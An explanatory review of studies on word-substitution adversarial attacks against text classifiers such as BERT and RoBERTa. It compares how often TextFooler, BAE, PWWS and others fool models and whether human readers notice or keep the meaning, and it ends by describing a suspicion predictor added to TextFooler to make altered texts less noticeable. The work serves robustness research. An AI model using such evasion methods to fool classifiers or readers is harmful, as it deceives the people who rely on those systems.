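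The workers often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer, so a middling score can result from a mix of firm approval and firm rejection.

The wording of the question also matters. Amazon's crowdsourcing site offers a ready-made form that asks how "similar" two sentences are. Morris and colleagues avoided it because people tend to call two sentences similar when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs.

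LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as putting "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick". Altering 3,115 texts raised the number of these cases from 20 to 294.

The researchers also asked workers whether a text was real or computer-altered. They used only TextFooler's versions of one-sentence film reviews, because judging long texts takes too much time, and mixed them with an equal number of originals. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They judged 57% of the 1,000 altered texts to be altered, and 18.6% of the originals.

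When workers called a text altered, they were right 75.4% of the time, but that figure depends on half the texts being altered. If only one text in a hundred were altered, about 3% of such judgments would be right, because the same workers would have many more unaltered texts to misjudge.

### Raising the thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for minimum similarity scores that match what people accept. They showed workers pairs of words, asked whether swapping them would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and settled on a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. Keeping that minimum, they generated texts at minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They measured sentence similarity with a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, whereas TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, so the two sentence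 minimums aren't directly comparable.

They called the resulting attack TFAdjusted. It searches the same way as TextFooler, but applies the two higher minimums and rejects any swap for which LanguageTool reports a new error. The table shows both attacks against BERT, followed by TFAdjusted's success rate with one constraint removed at a time.

| Measure | Long film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Short film reviews |
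|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Without the word minimum | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Without the sentence minimum | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The workers' accuracy at telling real from altered text fell from 69.2% to 58.8% on short film reviews. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts, in which TextFooler succeeded nine times and TFAdjusted once, by changing "clever bits" to "clever traits".

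The minimum similarity required between a word and its replacement restricted the attack most. Removing this minimum multiplied the success rate on short film reviews by five, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference. On long film reviews, the attack without the minimum did slightly better than TextFooler, probably because TextFooler still requires a word similarity of 0.5.

The constraints also affected success rates far more than the search method did. On short film reviews with TextFooler's constraints, TextFooler's greedy search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic search 95.0%. With the strict constraints, the figures were 10.6% and 12.0%. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's because its constraints allowed worse replacements. However, its search needs far fewer queries, 77 per text compared with 3,226.

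TFAdjusted's better examples were also slightly more useful for training than TextFooler's, but they did not make the models more robust. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts from 9,595 training reviews, and TFAdjusted produced 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the training data and trained five models on each combination. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered test reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Neither set changed robustness significantly, although Jin and colleagues had reported a gain. Robustness varied so much between training runs that a single run could have shown a gain by chance.

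### What a high similarity score lets through

LanguageTool finds no new grammar errors in TFAdjusted's texts because the attack discards every text in which LanguageTool finds one. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested the checker on 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors. They put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per text.

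The grammar checker misses most wrong verb forms, and this matters more when an attack sets a higher minimum for word similarity. Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates true synonyms from other kinds of replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms, so the minimum does keep out "bad" for "good", but only 0.627 for words that are synonyms in some other sense. For different forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", it was 0.433, worse than guessing, because embeddings place these forms closer together than synonyms. An attack with a high minimum therefore relies on changed word endings, many of them ungrammatical. TFAdjusted, for example, made the switch from "film" to "films" in the Philip Glass review.

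Sentence similarity scores were even less able to detect changes in meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news texts with random common words, the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Attacks often set the minimum acceptable score at about 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with antonyms gave scores about as high as replacing them with synonyms.

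Attacks choose replacement words from poor lists of candidates. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong one. PWWS takes replacements from a dictionary of synonyms without accounting for which sense the writer meant. "Recommend" can mean "commend" or "urge", but only "commend" fits "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee found that, of 26,600 replacements PWWS made in news texts, 20.2% matched the right sense and 75.4% matched a wrong one.

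No readers checked this sorting. A program chose the sense of each original word, and its mistakes would make some good swaps look like mismatches. The true share of good swaps may therefore be higher than 20.2%, though it is probably still less than half.

### People as attackers

People may be able to find word swaps that fool a model and still read correctly, even if software cannot judge meaning well. Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to try this on 170 long film reviews. The workers could replace words but not add or remove any. After each round of changes, a website showed them the confidence of the classifier, a RoBERTa model, and coloured the words that influenced the model most.

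The crowd workers fooled the model on 86% of reviews when they had no restrictions, and on 48.8% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowd workers.

Participants who had not altered any reviews then rated sentiment and naturalness from 1 to 5. Mozes and colleagues counted a review as positive if its average sentiment rating was above 3 and negative if it was below. In the table, "genuine errors" is the success rate multiplied by the share of successful texts that kept their sentiment. The last two columns cover only those texts.

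| Attacker | Success rate | Kept sentiment | Genuine errors | Loss of naturalness | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 515 |
| BAE, replacing only | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 293 |
| Particle swarm with sememes | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

The shares of reviews that kept their sentiment are probably a little too high, because the analysis left out reviews with an average of exactly 3, whose sentiment had become unclear to readers.

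Surprisingly, people preserved sentiment least often, probably because workers who see the model's confidence fall when they soften an opinion keep softening it. Readers notice the softening too. People's changes moved the average sentiment rating by 1.15 points, compared with 0.28 for TextFooler's. A program can also try hundreds of words until it finds one that affects the model but hardly affects readers.

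The workers' texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from any program's. TextFooler's texts lost significantly more naturalness than those of the genetic and sememe attacks. The genetic attack's texts appeared to gain naturalness, but the gain was small compared with the spread of the ratings. LanguageTool found extra errors in 34.7% of the workers' texts, 56.5% of TextFooler's and 92.4% of BAE's.

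People needed far fewer queries, but the count excludes the queries the website used to colour the words. The workers spent an average of 111 minutes on their four reviews, and nobody could reasonably ask them for thousands of attempts.

### Keeping the label but losing the meaning

One of the reviews in this study calls a film "one of the dullest movies" the writer has seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier then labelled the review "positive". The change reverses the meaning of the phrase, but the people who rated the review's sentiment still gave it an average of 1.0, the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the review was still negative.

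Bad word swaps are more likely to change the sentiment of a short review than a long one, which repeats its opinion many times. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) had people judge altered restaurant reviews of at most 50 tokens, 50 from each of three attacks on a recurrent network. Raters judged that TextFooler's versions kept their original sentiment 69% of the time. They also failed to confirm the original label for 14% of unaltered reviews, so the attack accounts for only about 17 of the 31 percentage points lost.

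A version of HotFlip that replaces whole words kept the sentiment of 57% of its texts. TYC, which shifts a word's embedding and then picks the nearest real word, kept it for only 33%. Xu and colleagues concluded that the attacks "cheat" by changing the sentiment of the text. They also gave the altered texts to a BERT classifier that the attacks had not targeted. BERT's label differed from the original most often on TYC's texts and least often on TextFooler's. But BERT may have labelled many of TYC's texts correctly, since two-thirds of them no longer clearly expressed their original opinion, so the result may not mean that TYC exploits weaknesses that many models share.

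Xu and colleagues' raters considered 74% of TextFooler's versions good paraphrases, a more favorable result than Morris and colleagues got. But Xu and colleagues ran a milder attack, which changed at most seven words and lowered the classifier's accuracy only to about 74%, so their sample contains texts that were easier to attack. Counting shared words was a poor substitute for asking people. HotFlip's altered reviews had a BLEU score of 80 against the originals, yet raters judged that 81% of them were not paraphrases.

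In the strictest test, Hauser and colleagues showed workers an 11-word window of text with one replaced word highlighted, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. They worried that people comparing two long documents would not look closely enough to notice a few bad words.

| Attack | Average rating | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
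| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

Of the four, BAE had the strictest minimum for sentence similarity but the worst ratings, probably because its language model proposes words that fit the context even if they change the meaning.

They then estimated how many complete attacks were valid, meaning that every swap in them was acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the estimate is

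P(valid) ≈ p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three words has a 1.4% chance. Averaged over the number of words each attack actually changed, the chance of being valid was about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that swaps are independent. If good swaps cluster in certain texts, more attacks will be valid than it predicts. In the extreme case, where each text has either only good swaps or only bad ones, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. Hauser and colleagues instead expect the formula to predict too many valid attacks, because readers who accept each change separately may still reject the combination.

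A sentiment classifier can still be wrong when an attack scores low on preserving meaning, because the classifier only has to identify whether the writer liked the film. It has failed if it labels the "neatest movies" review positive when every reader can tell that the writer hated the film. Rewrites from PLAT, the phrase-level attack by Lei and colleagues, also kept their sentiment far more often than their meaning. In translation, a change of meaning usually changes the correct output, so an attack has to preserve the meaning as well as the sentiment.

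### Language models as judges

Surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared the verdicts of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with those of two people on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.680 between the model and one person, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two people. On these examples, the model was about as good a judge as another person would have been, but the two people often disagreed about whether the meaning had changed.

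Judges of this kind handle misspellings poorly. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that alters texts in various ways, and its developers had Llama 3.3 compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. They also measured how many characters had changed, because a judge could otherwise score well by approving nearly identical texts. Llama gave low marks to character-level edits, although the developers expect readers to recover the meaning of such text. A judge that treats a typo as a change of meaning would wrongly dismiss many spelling attacks.

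Rewrites by recent models score well on looser tests. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), six language models rewrote human texts using 36 methods meant to fool detectors of machine-written text. GPT-4o's average ratings for preserved meaning ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5, depending on the method. Three people examined 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. This doesn't show that 92% preserved the meaning, because a rewrite can stay on topic and still make a different claim.

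Word-swap attacks still use the older scores in their search. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the target model's predicted label. It favours candidates with a high score from the Universal Sentence Encoder, no extra LanguageTool errors, few changed words and low perplexity. A language model rated its texts as preserving the original meaning better than those of competing attacks, but the search relies on two of the tools that Chiang and Lee found unreliable.

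### Are the models robust after all?

Because most of TextFooler's successes disappear under strict constraints, some researchers have concluded that the models were never very vulnerable. Hauser and colleagues titled their paper "BERT is Robust!" Morris and colleagues are more cautious, writing that models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar.

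They have good evidence that the published success rates were inflated. Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare each new version of a text with the original instead of the previous version, and then raised the minimums step by step. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | News | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, to the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
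| 0.5 | 0.88, to the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, to the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, to the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, to the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Hauser and colleagues lowered the attack success rates further by training BERT on texts with randomly replaced words. When the trained model also classified eight randomly altered copies of each text and combined the scores, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded. However, the attacks had targeted the model without the copies, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tried attacking the whole system.

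A low success rate under strict constraints shows only that one program, choosing from a short list of permitted words, found few errors. The list leaves out many good replacements. Morris and colleagues set their minimum similarity score for swapped words at 0.9, where people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved, but Hauser and colleagues found that people also accepted some swaps with lower scores. The minimum bans those swaps along with the bad ones, and the model may well fail on the banned swaps. The minimum also favours the changed word endings criticised by Chiang and Lee, who leave open whether attacks with real synonyms would succeed.

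The use of rare words in these attacks also fits either view. In news texts, the words that TextFooler replaced had appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and their replacements 18 times. Hauser and colleagues take this as a reason to add such words to the training data. But many correct English words are rare, and a classifier has a real weakness if it mislabels a review because the writer used them.

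The results differ when the test is whether a text keeps its label rather than its meaning. If 93% of TextFooler's film reviews kept their sentiment and the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, RoBERTa made real errors on about 92% of the reviews. Some of these texts read oddly, but their verdict was clear, so the model was not robust, at least for sentiment in long reviews.

The best test is to have people discard the bad examples, then see whether models still fail on the rest. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did this with 14 attack methods on five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. They kept texts that all three source models misclassified, and dropped word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled the remaining texts, and at least four of them chose the original label for only about 10% of the texts, which were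 kept.

That 10% is lower than the shares in the sentiment studies partly because the rule is stricter. It rejects a text when only three of five people choose the original label, and some unaltered sentences would probably fail too. Several tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, also depend on small details of wording.

Models did badly on the texts that remained after filtering. ELECTRA, one of the strongest language models of its time, fell from an average score of 93.16 on the ordinary tests to 41.69 on the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues had chosen texts that fool several models, so the drop overstates how often a typical attack would succeed. The filtered set has 4,978 test items. About 4,200 came from automatic attacks, and the rest were written by people or generated from templates people wrote. Valid adversarial examples therefore exist in large numbers,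 although attack programs produce many more invalid ones.

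## How often do readers notice?

An altered text can keep its correct label and still look tampered with. Until 2023, most researchers who built attacks had barely tested for this. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier papers and found that three had used no human readers. The papers that introduced TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack had each used two or three. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead surveyed 378 people about nine attacks.

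### A survey of 378 readers

The researchers attacked classifiers trained on long film reviews, short film reviews and reviews of restaurants and other services. They used TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE, the particle-swarm attack and three others: FGA, a faster version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues; IGA, another genetic attack; and a greedy attack that Kuleshov and colleagues published in 2018. The attacks produced 25,283 successful alterations, from which they drew about 3,200 texts of at most 50 words.

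The researchers recruited 378 participants, 200 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through LinkedIn and university networks. Of these participants, 136 were native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

In the first part of the questionnaire, participants read ten texts one at a time, five altered and five untouched, and never saw two versions of the same text. They labelled each one positive or negative, said whether it followed grammar rules, and rated how clear its meaning was from 1 to 4. They answered these questions before judging whether a computer had altered the text and, if so, which words.

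In the second part, they had to pick out a given number of altered words in each of four more texts. In the third, they compared the same four texts with their originals and judged whether the alterations had added grammar errors or changed the meaning.

Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. The table lists the results for each attack, from least to most suspected.

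| Attack | Suspected | Altered words located, number unknown | Altered words located, number known | Labelled correctly | Clarity (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 46.5% | 47.5% | 46.3% | 84.2% | 3.06 |
| BAE | 50.6% | 35.1% | 45.3% | 55.4% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 45.4% | 39.4% | 55.4% | 2.88 |
| IGA | 59.1% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 87.5% | 2.70 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 45.0% | 54.7% | 85.9% | 2.72 |
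| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 30.3% | 44.3% | 71.1% | 2.40 |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 57.6% | 65.9% | 86.8% | 2.71 |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 50.3% | 63.7% | 74.8% | 2.26 |
| Particle swarm | 68.5% | 46.7% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 2.34 |
| All altered texts | 60.33% | 45.28% | 52.38% | 71.86% | 2.60 |
| Untouched texts | 21.43% | – | – | 88.78% | 3.44 |

Readers labelled 71.86% of the altered texts correctly. They also mislabelled about 11% of the untouched texts, so the attacks account for roughly 17 of the 28 percentage points of error. For FGA, IGA, TextFooler and the Kuleshov attack, the difference in accuracy from untouched texts was not statistically significant. For BAE and CLARE, readers did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

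BAE and CLARE also aroused less suspicion than most other attacks. They use language models to find words that fit the sentence but may reverse the writer's opinion. A low suspicion rate is therefore a good sign only if readers still give the text its original label. FGA did well on both measures, although it had an advantage in how many words it could change.

The paper doesn't report how many altered texts readers both labeled correctly and did not suspect. If the two outcomes were independent, the share would be 0.719 × 0.397, or about 29%, compared with about 70% for untouched texts. The true share is probably somewhat higher if the texts that readers mislabel also tend to be the ones they suspect.

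### Finding the altered words

The location rate of 45.28% covers only the texts that readers had already called altered. If we count every altered word in the other texts as missed, the rate falls to about 27% (0.603 × 0.453).

Readers located 52.38% of the altered words when they knew how many to look for. Picking that many words at random would find about 23% of them on average, which was the average perturbation size (the share of words altered) in this part of the survey. A guesser who skipped words such as "the" and "of", which many attacks leave alone, would do a little better. Readers clearly beat guessing, but nearly half of their picks were wrong.

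Dyrmishi and colleagues write that knowing the number helped with every attack, but their table shows lower rates for CLARE and FGA. The two parts used different texts, so small differences for one attack may mean little.

Readers who suspect that a text has been altered often can't tell which words were changed. Readers suspected nearly two-thirds of BERT-Attack's texts but found only 30.3% of the altered words in the ones they suspected. They also marked many unaltered words, possibly because an odd replacement can make the words around it look wrong too.

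### Clarity, size and language skills

Readers suspected unclear texts far more often than clear ones. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", 75.7% of the "barely clear" ones, 56.7% of the "almost clear" ones and 25.5% of the "very clear" ones. The rate for "very clear" altered texts was only about four percentage points above the rate for untouched texts, so a word swap that leaves a review easy to understand may add very little suspicion.

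But the same person gave both answers, rating clarity just before judging who had written the text. One strange word could have both lowered the clarity rating and raised suspicion, so the figures don't show that unclear meaning caused the suspicion.

Larger perturbations also made readers more suspicious and lowered their ratings for clarity and for how well the text kept the original's meaning. Perturbation size had no detectable effect on how often readers located the changes or chose the correct label. The label result is surprising, since you'd expect more replacements to distort a review's verdict more.

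The 60.33% figure probably overstates how often readers would suspect the attacks' usual output, because readers suspect heavily altered texts more often and the study included many of them. The researchers deliberately sampled texts across eight bands, from under 5% of words altered up to 40%. About 63% of the judgments of altered texts were of texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. For TextFooler the share was 78%, although Jin and colleagues had reported that the attack changes an average of 16.7% of the words in short film reviews.

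Sampling also affects the comparison between attacks. FGA and IGA change at most 20% of a text's words, so readers never saw heavily altered versions from either. This limit may partly explain FGA's low suspicion rate, but readers suspected 59.1% of IGA's texts under the same limit.

Participants with professional English suspected that a computer had changed 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues interpret this as better detection, but they give no separate rates for untouched texts, so the professional group may have been more likely to suspect any text, altered or not. Native speakers located slightly more of the altered words than the other groups, and all three groups chose the correct label about equally often.

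### Did grammar errors make readers suspicious?

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors did not raise suspicion. In their table, the suspicion rate was 44.6% for altered texts with grammar errors, 73.0% for those without, and 63.6% where the reader was unsure whether there were any. On these figures, readers were more likely to suspect an altered text if its grammar was correct. That is possible, since a reader might take an error as a sign that a person wrote the text.

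Alternatively, the researchers may have reversed the answers by accident. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the reader saw no errors. The results table also has a column labelled "yes", but the researchers took it to mean that the reader saw errors. If the columns contain the original answers, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found grammatical, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

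Two other results fit this explanation. In the third part of the questionnaire, the grammar question was reversed, so participants judged whether the altered text introduced errors. An attack that often adds errors should also produce many texts that contain them, so the two measures should rise and fall together.

| Attack | "Errors exist" | "Errors added" |
|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 53.8% | 16.4% |
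| FGA | 44.6% | 34.5% |
| BAE | 44.2% | 29.0% |
| TextFooler | 39.1% | 50.5% |
| Kuleshov | 37.6% | 43.9% |
| Particle swarm | 37.4% | 39.1% |
| IGA | 36.4% | 47.0% |
| PWWS | 34.5% | 48.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 23.7% | 55.4% |

CLARE has the most errors by the first measure and the fewest by the second, while BERT-Attack is the reverse. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.91, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The researchers note that the two parts used different texts and warn against comparing them. But if the measures were positively correlated, using different texts would normally weaken the correlation and would be unlikely to make it strongly negative.

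The second result is that readers apparently reported fewer grammar errors as more words changed, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found more. The researchers took this as evidence that people and grammar checkers identify errors differently. If the answers were reversed, readers also reported more errors as more words changed, which matches LanguageTool's results.

This explanation is unconfirmed. The conference slides by Dyrmishi and colleagues repeat the three suspicion rates without a correction or an explanation of the coding. A later blog post about the survey, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, still presents grammar errors as less important than clear meaning. Dyrmishi (2023) released the participants' answers in *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*, so a recount could settle the question. Until then, the survey only weakly supports the claim that attackers can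 ignore grammar.

### Asking for degrees of suspicion

When readers can only label a text "human" or "computer", their answers don't show how sure they are. One film review begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". A misspelling attack changes "graced" to "gaced", which a reader could easily take for a typo. TextFooler changes the phrase to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which is much harder to explain as a writer's mistake.

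In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked crowd workers to rate on a five-point scale whether a computer had altered a text. A rating of 1 meant the worker was very confident that a human had written the text with no computer alteration, 3 meant the worker was uncertain, and 5 meant the worker was very confident that a computer had altered it.

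The researchers used short film reviews, averaging 21 words, and four attacks on a BERT classifier. Three were word-level: TextFooler, BAE's replacement version and the genetic attack. The fourth was the misspelling attack by Pruthi and colleagues, which could alter up to half the words in a review.

Workers rated 3,015 sentences, made up of 603 original reviews and four altered versions of each, one from each attack. Three workers rated 315 of the sentences, and one worker rated each of the others. Workers read in the instructions that people had originally written all the sentences and that a computer algorithm had altered some of them to fool another system, but not that four-fifths were altered.

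| Version | BERT's accuracy | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.9% | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Genetic | 43.0% | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 16.0% | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Misspellings | 51.8% | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 31.3% | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |

TextFooler hurt the classifier's performance the most but was among the least suspicious to readers. The ratings for TextFooler and the genetic attack did not differ significantly from those for the original texts, though both differences were close to the usual cut-off for significance. BAE and the misspelling attack were clearly more suspicious. All the average ratings were below 3, so workers tended to think a human had written even the altered texts.

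The workers often disagreed about the same sentence. To measure this, Tonni and colleagues took the middle one of the three ratings, m, and calculated how far the ratings lay from it on average:

δ = (|r₁ − m| + |r₂ − m| + |r₃ − m|) / 3

For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 4 have a middle value of 2 and give δ = (1 + 0 + 2)/3 = 1. δ ranges from 0, when all three workers agree, to 1.33, when one chooses 1 and another chooses 5. It averaged 0.61 over the 315 sentences. All three workers agreed on 43 sentences, and δ reached its maximum on 23.

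The researchers describe this as a difficult task on which people still share some intuition. They seem to share only a little, because δ would average about 0.70 if the three ratings for each sentence were drawn at random from the overall mix of ratings, not much worse than the observed 0.61. Workers disagreed least about the originals, at 0.50, and most about BAE's texts, at 0.71.

The crowd workers may have disagreed because some were careless, so Tonni et al. asked three colleagues, all native speakers who didn't know the purpose of the study, to rate 75 sentences. The three colleagues disagreed slightly more than the crowd workers did, with an average δ of 0.65.

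The researchers then tested whether readers' ratings depended on how common they believed altered texts to be. In a smaller survey with 750 ratings, they truthfully told workers that altered sentences outnumbered originals. The average rating rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered texts and from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals. The warning made workers more suspicious of both kinds of text, especially originals, so the gap narrowed.

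### Hits and false alarms

The two studies seem to agree on altered texts but not on originals. When Tonni and colleagues counted every rating from 2 to 5 as suspicion, 69% of all their texts were suspicious, which they described as closer to the 60.3% in the earlier survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. For altered texts alone, the figure is 71%. The same rule also flags 61% of the originals, compared with 21% in the earlier survey.

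A fair comparison needs both the hit rate (the share of altered texts that readers flag) and the false-alarm rate (the share of originals they flag). Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of originals left unflagged, so guessing gives 50%. A hit rate of 60.33% and a false-alarm rate of 21.43% give a balanced accuracy of (60.33 + 78.57)/2, or about 69%. The suspicion test by Morris and colleagues produced almost the same figure.

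The five-point ratings give different rates depending on where we draw the line:

| What counts as suspicion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 5 | 9% | 3% | 53% |
| Ratings of 4 or 5 | 27% | 17% | 55% |
| Ratings of 3 to 5 | 36% | 24% | 56% |
| Ratings of 2 to 5 | 71% | 61% | 55% |
| "Computer-altered" in the 2023 survey | 60% | 21% | 69% |

No cutoff brings the later study's result close to 69%. At a false-alarm rate of 21%, its workers would have caught about a third of the altered texts, while the participants in the 2023 survey caught 60%.

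We can also compare the studies without choosing a cutoff for the ratings. If we pick one altered text and one original at random from the later study, the altered text has the higher rating about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. For a yes-or-no question, the same calculation gives the balanced accuracy, so 58% is directly comparable with 69%. The table shows this measure for the three attacks that appear in both studies.

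| Attack | Yes-or-no survey, 2023 | Five-point ratings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 65% | 63% |
| Genetic (FGA) | 63% | 54% |
| TextFooler | 70% | 54% |

The studies' results are nearly the same for BAE and differ most for TextFooler. Tonni and colleagues note that the studies rank the two attacks in opposite order by how suspicious readers found them, and say they don't know why.

One possible reason is that the 2023 survey used more heavily altered texts, including TextFooler texts with up to 40% of their words changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Morris and colleagues also got 69% with TextFooler on short film reviews, which they had not selected for heavy alteration. The tasks also differed. Workers in the later study gave each text a single rating, while participants in the 2023 survey had to consider its verdict, grammar and clarity before judging who wrote it, which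 probably made them read more closely.

The share of altered texts may also have affected how often readers noticed the changes. Half of the texts were altered in the two studies that found 69%, compared with four-fifths in the later one. Someone who reads one odd sentence after another may start to treat odd wording as normal for film reviews. None of the studies tested this by varying the share of altered texts.

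All three studies asked people to look for tampering, so their rates don't show how often someone reading reviews for another purpose would become suspicious. None of them included rewrites by large language models. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks* acknowledges that the 2023 survey came before the surge in these models and that the models' fluent text may arouse much less suspicion.

### When altered texts are rare

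Half of the texts in the 2023 survey were altered. At that proportion, a reader who suspects that a text has been altered is right about 74% of the time. Altered texts would probably be much rarer on a real website.

If a site receives 10,000 reviews and 1% are altered, readers would flag about 60 of the 100 altered reviews at the rates found by Dyrmishi and colleagues. They would also flag 21.43% of the 9,900 genuine ones, or about 2,122. Only 60 of the 2,182 flagged reviews, or about 3%, would be altered.

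The general formula, with p for the share of texts that are altered, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, is

share of flagged texts that are altered = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The result depends on the ratio H/F, which in the 2023 survey is 60.33/21.43, or about 2.8. A flag therefore makes the odds that a text is altered 2.8 times as high. Odds of 1 to 99 become 2.8 to 99, which is again a probability of about 3%. If 10% of the reviews are altered, about 24% of flags are correct.

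With the five-point ratings, the ratio is only about 1.6 when ratings of 4 and 5 count as a flag, and below 1.2 when ratings from 2 to 5 count. If 1% of texts are altered, only about 1.6% of the texts flagged under the first rule would be altered ones, so a flag from one of these readers would be almost no evidence that a particular review had been altered.

Asking several people would help if they made their mistakes independently. Three independent flags at the rates from the 2023 survey would multiply the odds by about 22 and raise the share of correct flags from 3% to about 18%. But readers may share some mistakes, because some genuine sentences look odd to many people. Tonni and colleagues cite a review from Morris and colleagues' data that calls a film "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue". Five of ten readers judged the original to be computer-altered, and five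 of ten judged TextFooler's version the same way.

### Can a program predict suspicion?

Designers of attack programs usually try to keep the altered text close to the original, assuming that a close copy will seem natural. Tonni and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing their suspicion ratings with 11 automatic measures of similarity between the altered and original texts. The correlations were close to zero. The correlation for BLEU was −0.057, and the strongest was −0.138, for BLEURT, a trained model that scores how well one sentence matches another. Even the strongest correlation explains less than 2% of the variation in the ratings.

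Readers saw only one version of each review, so they couldn't judge how close it was to the original. A single strange word can reveal that a text was altered, even if the other 20 words are unchanged. Noise in the ratings also limits how well any measure can match them.

The researchers then built a program that predicts the ratings directly by averaging the predictions of two models. One is a version of BERT trained on the texts and their ratings. The other is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. It uses 322 numbers about each text, including the share of altered words, an average of its word embeddings, the results of two grammar checkers and a suspicion score from GPT-4.

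They tested the program on the 315 sentences with three ratings, using the middle rating as the correct answer. The correlation was 0.396 for BERT alone, 0.456 for the random forest, and 0.515 for the two together, which explains about a quarter of the variation. Among the types of text, the program did best on originals (0.50) and misspelled texts (0.49). Its correlation was only 0.15 on BAE's texts, which workers found most suspicious. Each of these groups had only 63 sentences, so the exact figures are uncertain.

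GPT-4 was less useful on its own. It rated an unaltered review 4 because the review predicted that a film would leave most people "yawning with admiration", and people don't usually yawn at things they admire. The reviewer had meant the phrase as a joke.

An attacker could use the predictor to choose less suspicious replacements. Tonni and colleagues added a constraint to TextFooler that rejects any version with a predicted rating above 2.5. They took the texts whose TextFooler versions exceeded that limit and removed cases where the new version's predicted rating seemed implausibly low, which left 23 pairs.

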